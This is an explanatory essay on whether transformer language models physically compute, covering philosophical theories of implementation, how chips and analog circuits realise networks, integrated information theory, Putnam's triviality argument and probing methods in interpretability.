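# Physical computation and transformer language models: whether they compute, and what that means for interpreting them

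## What it means to ask whether a language model computes

Physical computation is the computation that a concrete system performs, such as a calculator adding two numbers, a laptop sorting a list, or perhaps a brain recognising a face. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about what distinguishes these systems from other physical systems. Stones and thunderstorms also change state according to physical laws, but hardly anyone says they compute.

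Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give this argument a new case. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It may seem obvious that it computes, since it runs on computer chips. Researchers who study the inside of these models often make more specific claims, such as that a model adds two numbers by one procedure rather than another. Whether such a claim is true, and even whether it has a definite meaning, depends on what it takes for something to compute.

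### Computation in mathematics and in matter

Mathematicians can study computation without any physical machine. In the 1930s Alan Turing defined an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions, and Alonzo Church defined computable functions in different terms. The two definitions turned out to cover the same functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that most functions on the natural numbers can't be computed by any Turing machine, because there are uncountably many such functions but only countably many Turing machines. The proof doesn't depend on any physical facts, since a Turing machine in this sense is an abstract object, like a triangle.

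Yet people say that a laptop runs an algorithm. How can a physical object carry out something mathematical? Philosophers call this the problem of implementation, and the mathematical theory of computation does not solve it.

Engineers rarely notice the problem because they start from the mathematics. In *When Does a Physical System Compute?*, Dehghani describes the usual order of work, which is to begin with a computable function, choose a formal model of computation, then build a device that implements the model. The builder of a calculator decides which voltage counts as a 1 and can check the finished circuit against the plan, but nobody has such a plan for a brain. Language models are an intermediate case. Engineers designed the chips in the usual order, but an automatic training process set the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody planned what procedures those numbers would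 implement.

Simulating a system on a computer does not show that the system itself computes. Meteorologists simulate hurricanes on supercomputers, but it does not follow that hurricanes compute. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, traces the confusion to two uses of the word "computational". "Computational astrophysics" means studying the heavens with computers, and no one in that field takes the planets to be computing. "Computational neuroscience" can mean studying the brain with computers, or studying a brain that itself computes, and Shagrir quotes a 2006 introduction to a special issue of *Science* that passes from one meaning to the other without comment. The online notebook *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* (2022) accepts a very wide use of "compute", but grants that it sounds odd to say the planets are computing their orbits, and favors a principled restriction.

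People can also confuse simulation with computation when they study language models. Suppose a researcher writes a short program that predicts every answer a model gives to addition problems, including the wrong ones. The program simulates the model's behaviour well, but that alone is no evidence that the model goes through the program's steps, just as an accurate weather forecast is no evidence that the weather solves equations.

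A definition of computing also depends on what one contrasts computing with, as Shagrir shows. The logician Kurt Gödel contrasted it with mathematical insight, so he took its distinguishing feature to be that it proceeds without regard to meaning. That feature doesn't distinguish computing from digestion, which also proceeds without regard to meaning. In 1988, the neuroscientists Terrence Sejnowski and Christof Koch and the philosopher Patricia Churchland wanted to distinguish computation in the brain from mere chemistry, and they said nearly the opposite of Gödel, that a computational explanation refers to the information that signals carry. People who say that a chatbot "merely computes" usually have Gödel's kind of contrast in mind. Theories of physical computation instead distinguish computing from physical processes such as digestion and storms, and they leave open whether a thing that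 computes also understands.

### Three questions about computing systems

"Does it compute?" combines several questions. Williams (2023) separates three in *Implementation and Interpretation*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy. The individuation question is how computing systems differ from systems that do not compute. The implementation question is under what conditions a physical system implements a given computational structure, such as a particular automaton or program. The interpretation question is which computational process the system performs, including what its states stand for.

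A physical system's implementation can stay the same while its interpretation changes. In one kind of logic gate, for example, the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND. If high voltage stands for 0, the same gate computes OR. The physics and the pattern of causes and effects are identical under both interpretations.

Williams thinks that much of the philosophical literature has conflated these questions. The philosopher David Chalmers asked in 1995 what it takes for a physical system to implement "a given computation". Some later writers took him to be asking about abstract structure, and others about which particular process is going on. According to Williams, this led to a long dispute over whether computation is defined by structure or by representation, when theories of both kinds could have been parts of one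 account. On this view, a full theory must explain implementation and interpretation but need not address individuation.

Not everyone would accept this settlement. Shagrir argues that laptops and brains compute partly because some of their states represent things, and that hurricanes don't compute because their states represent nothing. On this view, meaning helps determine which systems compute at all. Williams allows semantic theorists to hold this view but denies that it is a theory of implementation. They may reasonably reply that accepting his position would concede the point in dispute.

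The distinction is useful for language models whoever is right. One question about individuation is whether a rack of chips running a chatbot belongs with calculators or with thunderstorms. One about implementation is whether the causes and effects inside the network match the steps of long addition, and one about interpretation is whether some pattern of internal numbers stands for Texas. Evidence on one of these questions is often weak evidence on another. For example, a pattern might stand for Texas, by any reasonable standard, even if the network never uses it to work anything out.

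### A transformer in outline

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula predicts text well, and they then stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing a particular text.

*Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs by an engineer who worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, describes the transformer design using the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A table then supplies a vector for each token, in this case a list of 12,288 numbers. The vectors pass through 96 layers, one after another. Each layer reads the vectors, computes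 something and adds the results back in, rather than replacing the vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all the layers pass information to one another.

Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and it consists of many attention heads working side by side. To the vector at position i, a head adds

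W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual-stream vector at position j, W_V and W_O are matrices of weights, and the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions. The number A_ij is the share that position j gets in the total. The head computes these shares afresh for every text, from the vectors themselves, so the same head can fetch information from different places in different sentences.

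The other part of the layer, called the feed-forward part or MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on each position separately. It contains units called neurons, 49,152 per layer in GPT-3. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input tokens to these probabilities is called a forward pass. To write a reply, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A calculation can therefore spread over many forward passes if the model writes out intermediate results that later passes take as input.

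Newer models keep this outline. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b, has a residual stream of 2,880 numbers and 64 heads per layer. Its feed-forward part consists of 128 alternative blocks called experts, and a small routing component selects four of them for each token. According to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025), the model has 36 layers and uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights to process each token.

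Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no special reason to treat the individual numbers in the vector as the units in which the network works. A researcher looking for a variable of an algorithm, such as "the last digit of the sum", first has to choose how to divide up the activations, and there are infinitely many ways to do so.

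Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside such networks, and they use a few basic terms. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name. A circuit is a set of features or components and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, though the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers set part of the network to a chosen value and observe what changes downstream.

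*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses most of these notions in one small experiment. The researchers had Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. They found a group of features for Texas between the features for Dallas and those for Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence of a two-step procedure than a probe could give, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer as expected. It does not show that the model used only these two steps, and the researchers also found a shortcut in the network that ran alongside them.

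### One sum, two questions

Given "36+59=", the same model outputs 95. This raises two questions. The hardware question is whether the chips compute the network's function, the mapping from input tokens to next-token probabilities that the weights define. The algorithm question is whether the network, in computing that function, carries out an algorithm for addition, and if so, which one.

The hardware question looks fairly easy. Engineers built the circuits to multiply and add binary numbers, programmers specified the order of the operations, and anyone with the weights can check the chips' results against the formula, up to small rounding errors. Philosophers can still dispute what makes it true that the chips compute the function, but an account that denied that they do would also have trouble explaining how pocket calculators compute.

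The algorithm question is harder, because nobody wrote an addition routine into the model. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) stress in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a language model's algorithms come out of training, unlike the hand-written rules of older AI programs. Many algorithms would give the right answer here. The network might store a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, or it might use the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1. Lindsey and colleagues instead found signs of two pathways, one arriving at a sum near 92 and the other at a sum ending in 5, which combine to give 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1. They traced the pathways using the method of a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, in a stand-in for the model that has more readable parts in place of the feed-forward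 layers. The pathways are therefore initially a hypothesis about the original model.

The chips that run a language model compute the network's function whatever its weights are, so the fact that they do cannot distinguish a network that adds from one that does not. If someone overwrote all the weights with random numbers, the chips would compute the new network's function just as reliably, and the output would be gibberish. Considering only networks that always get the sum right doesn't help, because a stored table and the school method of addition give the same answer for every input.

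The forward pass is itself an algorithm, a long list of multiplications and additions that the chips follow step by step, so the network does run an algorithm in that sense. Theqestion here is whether it also runs a further one, with far fewer steps, whose variables are things like digits and sums. A sceptic can accept the forward pass and deny that there is anything further to find. The Made of Bugs post likens interpretability to reverse-engineering a large program without its source code. This comparison is a little too encouraging, because a compiled program usually had source code that could be recovered, while no one ever wrote any for a language model's weights, and there is no guarantee that a short, readable description of them exists.

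Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, makes a related point using the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. Knowing the implementation is not enough to determine the algorithm, and Kelly observes that in language models the training task and the machinery are both well understood. However, Kelly's implementation level includes the parallel hardware, while Ku and colleagues put the artificial neurons and their circuits at that level. Marr's scheme therefore has one level for both the hardware and the network, which erases the distinction between the hardware question and the algorithm question.

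In Williams's terms, both are implementation questions, one about how chips relate to a network and the other about how a network relates to a simpler procedure. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it takes in general for a system to implement a computation, and they work out their answer largely on deep neural networks. The answer depends on how strict the match between system and computation has to be. By the loosest test philosophers have proposed, a rock warming in the sun implements a computation, and Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules for matching may likewise allow too many claims about what a network represents.

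## Which physical system does the computing: the chips or the network

Someone who says that a language model computes could mean that the chips compute or that the network does. Whether these are one computing system or two depends on how much of the network physically exists when the chips run it. Even a single multiplication illustrates the problem.

### From a voltage to an activation

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer starts from a weighted sum,

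z_i = Σ_j W_ij · x_j

where x_j is the j-th number in the vector that the layer reads and W_ij is the weight that neuron i gives to it. Working out this sum for all the neurons is a matrix multiplication. In GPT-3 one such matrix holds 12,288 × 49,152 weights, about 604 million, and the chips perform one multiplication per weight for every token.

Take one of these products, with x_j = 1.5 and W_ij = −0.75. Chips often store such numbers in 16 bits. In the common format bfloat16, one bit gives the sign s, eight bits give an exponent e and seven give a fraction f, and the whole pattern stands for

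(−1)^s · 2^(e−127) · (1 + f/128)

1.5 is stored as 0 01111111 1000000, and −0.75 as 1 01111110 1000000. To multiply them, a circuit compares the sign bits, adds the exponents (subtracting the extra 127) and multiplies the values encoded by the last seven bits, which are both 1.5, to get 2.25. This value has to lie between 1 and 2, so the circuit halves it to 1.125 and raises the exponent by one. The result is 1 01111111 0010000, which stands for −1.125.

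A chip multiplies binary numbers by adding shifted copies of one of them, and it adds using logic gates. In each column, gates take two bits and a carry, output 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and pass on a carry if at least two are. A gate consists of a few transistors, which are switches that a voltage opens or closes. Engineers count voltages in a high band as 1 and voltages in a low band as 0. Each gate pushes its output well into one of the two bands, so small disturbances die out.

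The chip adds up the 12,288 products, usually in a 32-bit format to limit rounding error, applies the layer's nonlinear function and stores the result, which is called the activation. Physically, the activation is a pattern of charges or voltages that stays at some address for as long as the program needs it. Voltage bands stand for bits, bit patterns stand for numbers, and an address at a given moment stands for a neuron. Engineers and programmers settled all these conventions before the run began.

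### The argument from digital hardware

The argument that a running model physically computes starts from the fact that digital chips compute. The chips running the model execute the program that defines the network, and a machine that executes a program computes the function that the program defines. So the chips compute the network's function.

Hardly anyone disputes that digital chips compute, though philosophers disagree about what makes this true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes digital computers as systems that manipulate strings of clearly distinguishable states, using operations that depend on each state's position in the string. The multiplier fits this description, since a 1 among the exponent bits has a different effect from a 1 among the fraction bits. Philosophers who define computing by causes can point out that different inputs to a gate would have caused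 a different output. Those who require meaning can point to the numbers that the designers assigned to the bit patterns. Even those who think computing exists only relative to an observer would count chips, because people interpret them as computing. A chip's finite memory makes it strictly less than a universal Turing machine, but people don't treat that as a reason to deny that laptops are computers.

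More than one program defines the network, so the claim that the chips execute the program that defines it needs more care. Addition is exact in mathematics, but chips round, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, the bfloat16 format can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. If a chip adds 1 to 256 in this format, the sum rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first and then adds 256, it gets 258. Using 32-bit running totals makes the discrepancies far smaller but does not eliminate them.

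The order of the additions depends on how the software divides up the matrix, which can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. The same prompt sent twice to the same model can therefore produce slightly different token scores. Even if the software always takes the token with the highest score, the model may pick a different token when two are nearly tied, and the replies diverge from there. Operators also choose less precise number formats to save memory. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in a format that takes little more than four bits per weight.

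The chips still compute, since on every run they carry out definite operations on definite bit patterns. But "the network's function" is a loose phrase, because the weights determine a family of similar functions and each run computes one of them. This looseness is harmless for most claims about a model's algorithm, since a procedure for adding 36 and 59 ought to survive a change in the sixth decimal place of an activation. If a proposed mechanism appeared in 16-bit precision and vanished in eight-bit, the researcher proposing it would need to explain the difference.

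A system that executes a program also computes the program's function, even when the program simulates a network, because a function's output is the same however it is produced. This makes a simulated network unlike a simulated hurricane, which blows nothing down. A program that imitates a calculator step by step and then displays 95 has added 36 and 59. Turing's universal machine works on the same principle when it reads a coded description of another machine and produces the output that machine would have produced.

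However, a simulation may not preserve the internal organisation of the machine it simulates. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, distinguish two ways to build a physical version of an abstract transformer. Engineers can program the architecture and evaluate its formulas numerically, in which case the physical machine need not be organised like the network. Or they can build components that interact as the network's parts do. The chatbots now in wide use were all built the first way, so the argument from digital hardware shows that their hardware computes the network's function but leaves open whether it shares the network's structure.

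### Where the neurons are

A diagram of a transformer shows thousands of neurons side by side, each with its own connections. The chip instead reuses the same multiplier circuits for one neuron, then another, then a neuron in the next layer. It loads the weights, which the diagram draws as permanent connections, from memory as the program runs. A fault in one multiplier could therefore corrupt products for many neurons in many layers, whereas damage to a single neuron in the diagram would not.

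Large models correspond even less closely to individual chips. The weights of the biggest models do not fit on one chip, so operators divide them among several, and one forward pass runs across them. Operators may put different layers on different groups of chips, or they may give each chip a slice of every matrix. In the second case, several chips may each compute part of one neuron's weighted sum and then exchange their partial results. Fetching weights from memory is slow compared with multiplying, so the software stacks vectors from many conversations together and multiplies them all by the weights it has just fetched. A chip's activity at one moment can therefore belong to many forward passes.

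In a 2025 paper on what people talk to when they talk to language models, David Chalmers considers whether the language model is the hardware, a virtual instance or a thread. A virtual instance is a running copy of the model that the software keeps distinct from other copies, whichever chips it runs on. A thread follows one conversation from message to message, even if different instances handle different messages.

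The hardware looks like the weakest candidate. A user's first message may go to one group of chips and the second to another, which can rebuild the intermediate results from the text so far. On the hardware view, the user has then talked to two things in one conversation, each of which was also handling many other people's conversations. Questions about algorithms don't require choosing one candidate for every case. A claim about how the network adds two numbers in a single forward pass concerns an instance that lasts for that pass, while a calculation the model writes out over hundreds of tokens belongs to the thread.

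Interpretability researchers assume that neurons exist in some sense when they intervene on them. To intervene, they add a line of code that overwrites a number in memory between two steps of the forward pass. This can reasonably be called intervening on a neuron, because the code changes physical charges, the next steps use the changed value, and every later activation follows from it according to the network's equations.

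The researcher has to overwrite a value before the next layer reads it, or the change has no effect. When several chips hold copies of the same vector, the researcher has to change all of them. The fastest programs merge several steps and never write some intermediate values to main memory. To change those values, the researcher has to run a slower program that does write them, so the experiment is on a slightly different physical process from the one that serves customers.

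A neuron therefore exists in the hardware as a variable. One can set its value, and doing so has the right effects, even though no component of the chip corresponds to the neuron. That can be enough for causal abstraction, which compares a simple causal model with a detailed one by matching interventions. Chalmers's own account of implementation is stricter because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it requires a separate physical component for each part of the computation. Memory cells might qualify, although the program may reuse the same cells for something else a moment later.

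### The objection from integrated information theory

The most exact argument that a computer lacks the causal structure of what it simulates comes from integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. Its defenders identify an experience with the causes and effects inside a physical system, so they have had to define causal structure precisely. One can use their definitions to compare a computer with the system it simulates without accepting that they measure consciousness.

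*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares small systems of on-off units with a simple stored-program computer that simulates them. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) returns to the same case. The simulated system, or target, has four units, P, Q, R and S, and a table gives the state that follows each of their possible joint states. The computer has 117 units. Four data registers hold the simulated state, other registers hold the target's table as a program, a selecting circuit uses both to find the next state, and a clock controls when the registers change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

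IIT researchers measure a system's integration by finding the cut into parts that least changes its power to constrain its own past and future states. The size of that change is φ_s. If some cut changes nothing, φ_s is zero and the system does not count as a whole. A set of units that maximises φ_s is a complex. A further quantity, Φ, adds up the causes and effects that groups of units within the complex specify, along with the overlaps between them.

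The four target units form a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Marshall and colleagues then had the computer simulate a different four-unit target, which follows an updating rule called Rule 110. The new target's causal structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer's stayed simple and much the same. They conclude that, according to IIT, conventional computers are not conscious whatever they run, though they leave the question open for chips with a more brain-like layout.

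An earlier paper from the same school, *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), goes further and denies that a simulation has any causal structure, on the grounds that it is virtual. This conclusion is too hasty, because the four data registers are physical. If someone flipped the register for P at the right moment, the computer would go on to the state that the target would have reached if someone had flipped P itself. Looking at only those four registers, once every eight updates, reveals the target's whole pattern of dependence.

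IIT researchers answer that nobody is free to choose which units to look at. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) set out the rule that a system's units, fine or coarse, are the ones that maximise its integrated information. Under this rule, they argue, the computer's units do not correspond to the function it simulates, and bottlenecks in its design keep it from forming one large complex. The two sides can agree on how the registers respond to being flipped, but they disagree about whether the right responses are enough or whether a set of variables must also score higher on integrated information than every rival set.

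Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a functionalist position against IIT. They agree that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself and not to somebody's clever description of it, and they too test for it with interventions. Their example has two binary variables, x and y, and an input u, with the update rule

x′ = y,  y′ = x XOR u

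where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A machine with one register for each variable responds correctly when someone sets either register. A lookup table that stores the right output for every history of inputs behaves the same from outside, but it contains nothing one could set that plays the part of y. A machine that lays the process out in space, with fresh nodes for every time step, also gives the right outputs. Holding y fixed in that machine takes a coordinated change to a whole row of nodes, where the first machine needs a change to one register. Kanai and Ma accept the register machine as a realisation of the target. They reject the table, and they reject the laid-out machine too if the lasting register is part of what matters.

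They argue against IIT that treating hardware elements as the units is an outsider's choice, since a unit might be a combination of elements. They also question the postulate of exclusion, which allows only one grain of description to count. They do not claim to have refuted the postulate, and they say that whether a simulation could be conscious depends on whether the postulate is true. They also do not say that ordinary computers pass their test. Much of their argument depends on which interventions count as "admissible", and critics could fairly ask for a sharper rule.

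Transformers don't fit either side's examples very well. In Kanai and Ma's laid-out machine, many physical parts share the role of one variable. On a chip, by contrast, one circuit plays the role of thousands of neurons in turn, and the chip passes only if the contents of its memory at particular moments count as states of the chip.

IIT has a different difficulty. In a forward pass, each layer affects only later ones, and *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that a purely feed-forward system has a Φ of zero. A single forward pass would therefore score zero even if engineers built every neuron as its own piece of silicon. Feeding each chosen token back in creates a loop, but only across successive passes. Because the network itself has no integration within a pass, the chips' low integration cannot show that they have lost the network's causal structure.

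### Hardware that does the network's operations itself

Some engineers are pursuing the other route, in which the material does the work. Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Silicon*, survey attempts with light, fluids, springs, chemical reactions and living tissue. Conventional chips realise a neural network indirectly, through Boolean logic, they write, whereas in a physical neural network the physical interaction is the computation. Electricity gives the simplest example. A voltage V_j across a resistor of conductance G_ij drives a current G_ij · V_j, and where wires meet, the currents add up:

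I_i = Σ_j G_ij · V_j

This is a neuron's weighted sum, obtained without bits, multiplier circuits or a program. But noise often keeps the precision of such devices below that of 32-bit numbers.

A transformer is harder to build from resistors than older kinds of network. A resistor multiplies an input by a fixed weight, but attention has to multiply parts of the input by one another, which a plain network of resistors cannot do. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) describes attention as a set of simple networks in which the outputs of some become the weights of others.

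In October 2026, Abbott and Machta (2026), in *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning*, published a design that gets around this with transistors, though the learned weights are still adjustable resistors. Each token enters as a set of 12 voltages. Small four-transistor circuits compare the voltages for the last token with those for each token in the sequence, and let through the most current where the two agree. The total current is the score for that position, and it replaces the multiplication in ordinary attention. Amplifiers turn the scores into voltages v_s, and these control a row of transistors that divide up a fixed current I:

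i_s = I · e^(v_s/τ) / Σ_b e^(v_b/τ)

where τ is a constant of the transistors. Ordinary attention heads use the same formula, called softmax, to turn scores into the shares A_ij. A digital chip has to calculate the exponentials and divide by their total. In the circuit the shares add up correctly because there is only so much current to go round.

The basic circuit has 1,155 components and 444 independently trained resistances. For training, Abbott and Machta double it, to 3,217 components. The average of each pair of voltages carries the ordinary computation, while the difference carries an error signal backwards, which each resistor can use to adjust itself.

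They trained the circuit on strings such as "a1 e5 c3 a?", where the right answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier "a". The tests used letters from outside the training set, so the circuit could not have memorised the pairs. It learned the task, even when trained with a crude approximation of the error signal. Random guessing would be right one time in six, and copying a random number from the string one time in four.

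So far the circuit exists only in simulation, so Abbott and Machta's transformer is currently a program running on a digital computer. They call the circuit an idealised sketch, and it has a single attention layer and no feed-forward part.

Even a finished version would not match the network part for part. The stage that mixes the tokens draws current, so the 12 features would interfere with each other if one softmax circuit fed them all. The design therefore has 12 copies of that circuit. One attention share is then 12 separate currents, and a researcher who wanted to set it would have to change all 12 together, much as with copies of a vector on several digital chips.

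Influence can also run in directions that the network's diagram does not show. In Abbott and Machta's first, simpler network of resistors and diodes, current through the output resistors disturbs the hidden nodes, so a circuit with three hidden nodes can produce a curve with five kinks. The standard network it is meant to embody, which has three hidden neurons, cannot produce that curve. Digital gates largely block such backward influence, so in this respect the numbers in an ordinary chip's memory may follow the network's causal structure more faithfully than a circuit built to resemble the network.

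## Implementation as a match between states, and why a rock then computes everything

Saying that a memory cell holds a neuron's activation requires a correspondence between electric charges and numbers. The oldest philosophical theory of implementation requires only such a correspondence. Taken literally, the theory implies that a rock lying in the sun runs a program and, with a slightly longer argument, that it runs nearly every program. Almost no philosophers accept this conclusion, but it is hard to say where the argument goes wrong. Interpretability researchers who read properties off a network's activations face a milder version of the same problem.

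### The simple mapping account

Hilary Putnam proposed the theory in the 1960s, and it now goes by the name of the simple mapping account. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a physical system S performs a computation C if and only if

1. there is a mapping f from the physical states of S to the states of C, and
2. for every step s₁ → s₂ in the rules of C, if S is in a state that f maps to s₁, then S goes into a state that f maps to s₂.

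Physical quantities usually vary continuously, while an automaton has separate states, so f normally assigns a group of physical states to one computational state. *Computation in Context* (2024) writes this grouping into the definition. Chip engineers group states this way when they count every voltage in the high band as 1. But the definition doesn't limit which states can be grouped together. Its second condition also concerns only what S actually does, so a state that S never enters satisfies it automatically.

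The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the account with a rock that warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3 on a sunny morning. The computation is a NOT gate whose output returns as its next input, so that it alternates between 0 and 1. If T and T+2 map to 0, and T+1 and T+3 map to 1, the warming rock implements the gate and computes 0101. Under another mapping, the same rock implements a traffic light, with T as red, T+1 as green, T+2 as amber and T+3 as red again.

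### Putnam's proof and Searle's wall

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss thought of a more unsettling case, which William Lycan first discussed in print in 1981. A pail of water contains a huge number of microscopic processes, and for a moment some of them might happen to match the steps of a human mind's program. Hinckfuss needed luck for this. Putnam, who had turned against his own earlier theory of mind, published a proof in 1988 that needs none. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it for an automaton without inputs, which is just a set of states and a rule giving the successor of each:

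1. Choose any physical system, such as a rock, and any period, such as 12:00 to 12:07. Divide the period into seven minutes.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary object and keeps changing it slightly.
3. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. Since no total state recurs, these sets do not overlap.
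4. Choose an automaton and write down its first seven states. Putnam's example alternates between two states, which gives ABABABA.
5. Map every state in s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and every state in s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B.
6. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through states that map to A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton's rule requires.

For a different automaton, only the fourth and fifth steps change. So every system that never repeats itself implements every automaton without inputs.

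John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because "some pattern of molecule movements" in it had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program.

The two arguments rest on different assumptions. Putnam's requires a system, however simple, that never repeats a state, complete freedom in grouping its states, and a definition of implementation that covers only one actual run. Searle's requires a great many moving parts, and he asserts that a matching pattern exists among them without constructing it. He also assumes that computing is only a matter of assigning 0s and 1s, though he concedes that a tighter definition would probably keep walls from running every program. His deeper objection, that physical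 states are symbols only for an observer, doesn't depend on his claim about walls.

Chalmers declines to dismiss Putnam's groups of states as unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could exclude them. Computers also group physically very different states, for instance when the same number is stored as a charge in a chip and as a magnetised spot on a disk.

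Putnam didn't think rocks implement automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock has the wrong inputs and outputs. For such automata he argued for a weaker claim, that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. The weaker claim is more damaging for language models because, if true, it means that a network that adds correctly uses the school method, a stored table and every other method of addition at once.

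Pancomputationalism is the view that everything computes. The unlimited version holds that every sufficiently complex system performs every computation, or a vast number of unrelated ones. Limited versions hold that every system performs at least one computation, or a few, and that objective facts determine which. Chalmers accepts a limited version, since everything implements a single-state automaton. Critics object that limited versions still put rocks in the same class as laptops. That is a fair complaint about the word "computer", but we can still ask which algorithm a network runs. A claim that the network carries a 1 can be false under a limited version, though it could hardly be false under the unlimited one.

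### A transformer relabelled as a chess program

One can repeat Putnam's construction on a transformer in an afternoon. Give gpt-oss-120b the prompt "36+59=" and record the residual-stream vector at the last token after each of its 36 layers. Call these vectors h₁ to h₃₆. In practice no two of them will be identical. Then run a chess program on some opening position for 36 steps and save the full contents of its memory at each step as c₁ to c₃₆. Now define

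f(h_k) = c_k  for k = 1, …, 36

If the chess program returns to an earlier state, f maps two vectors to that state. Under this mapping, the network analyses a chess position during its forward pass, even though it outputs 95. If the network writes a reply of 1,000 tokens, the recording has 36,000 vectors and can cover 36,000 steps of the chess program. Nothing in the simple mapping account rules this out.

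Like the chess mapping, a probe is a mapping from activations to labels that somebody chose. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on some inputs and then test the probe on others. The chess mapping would fail that test because it assigns nothing to new vectors. A probe that passes is therefore much less arbitrary than Putnam's mapping for the rock.

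The mapping may still do some of the computing. *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work, that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. Suppose the early layers of a network hold the numbers 36 and 59 but have not yet added them. A large probe could read off both numbers, add them itself and output 95. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network had already computed the sum.

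### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much a probe contributes. They worked on tasks such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe might learn that the vector for "walk" gets the label "verb" without using anything the network knows about grammar. To test for this, one gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and applies it wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the list, or so Hewitt and Liang reasoned. They defined

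selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy. In the older language model ELMo, probes on the second layer labelled parts of speech about as accurately as probes on random representations did, but with much higher selectivity.

The measure has known weaknesses. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve a control task. The table gives each word the label it had in training and gives new words the most common label. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is right for 20% of them, the table scores 96%. A high control score therefore shows that a probe can store a word list, which is much easier than working out grammar. *Probing via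 Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. So the score depends on how easily words can be identified from the network's vectors, as well as on the probe.

Random labels are still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents selectivity as the answer to the worry about powerful probes. But recent papers often shuffle the labels across examples, which is a different test. When *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled a three-way label on 13 models, accuracy averaged 0.33, which is chance, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a probe to predict the final answer of the model DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions. The probe scored 88%, compared with 28% when trained on random labels, and the paper concludes that the probe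 reads out information without doing extra computation of its own.

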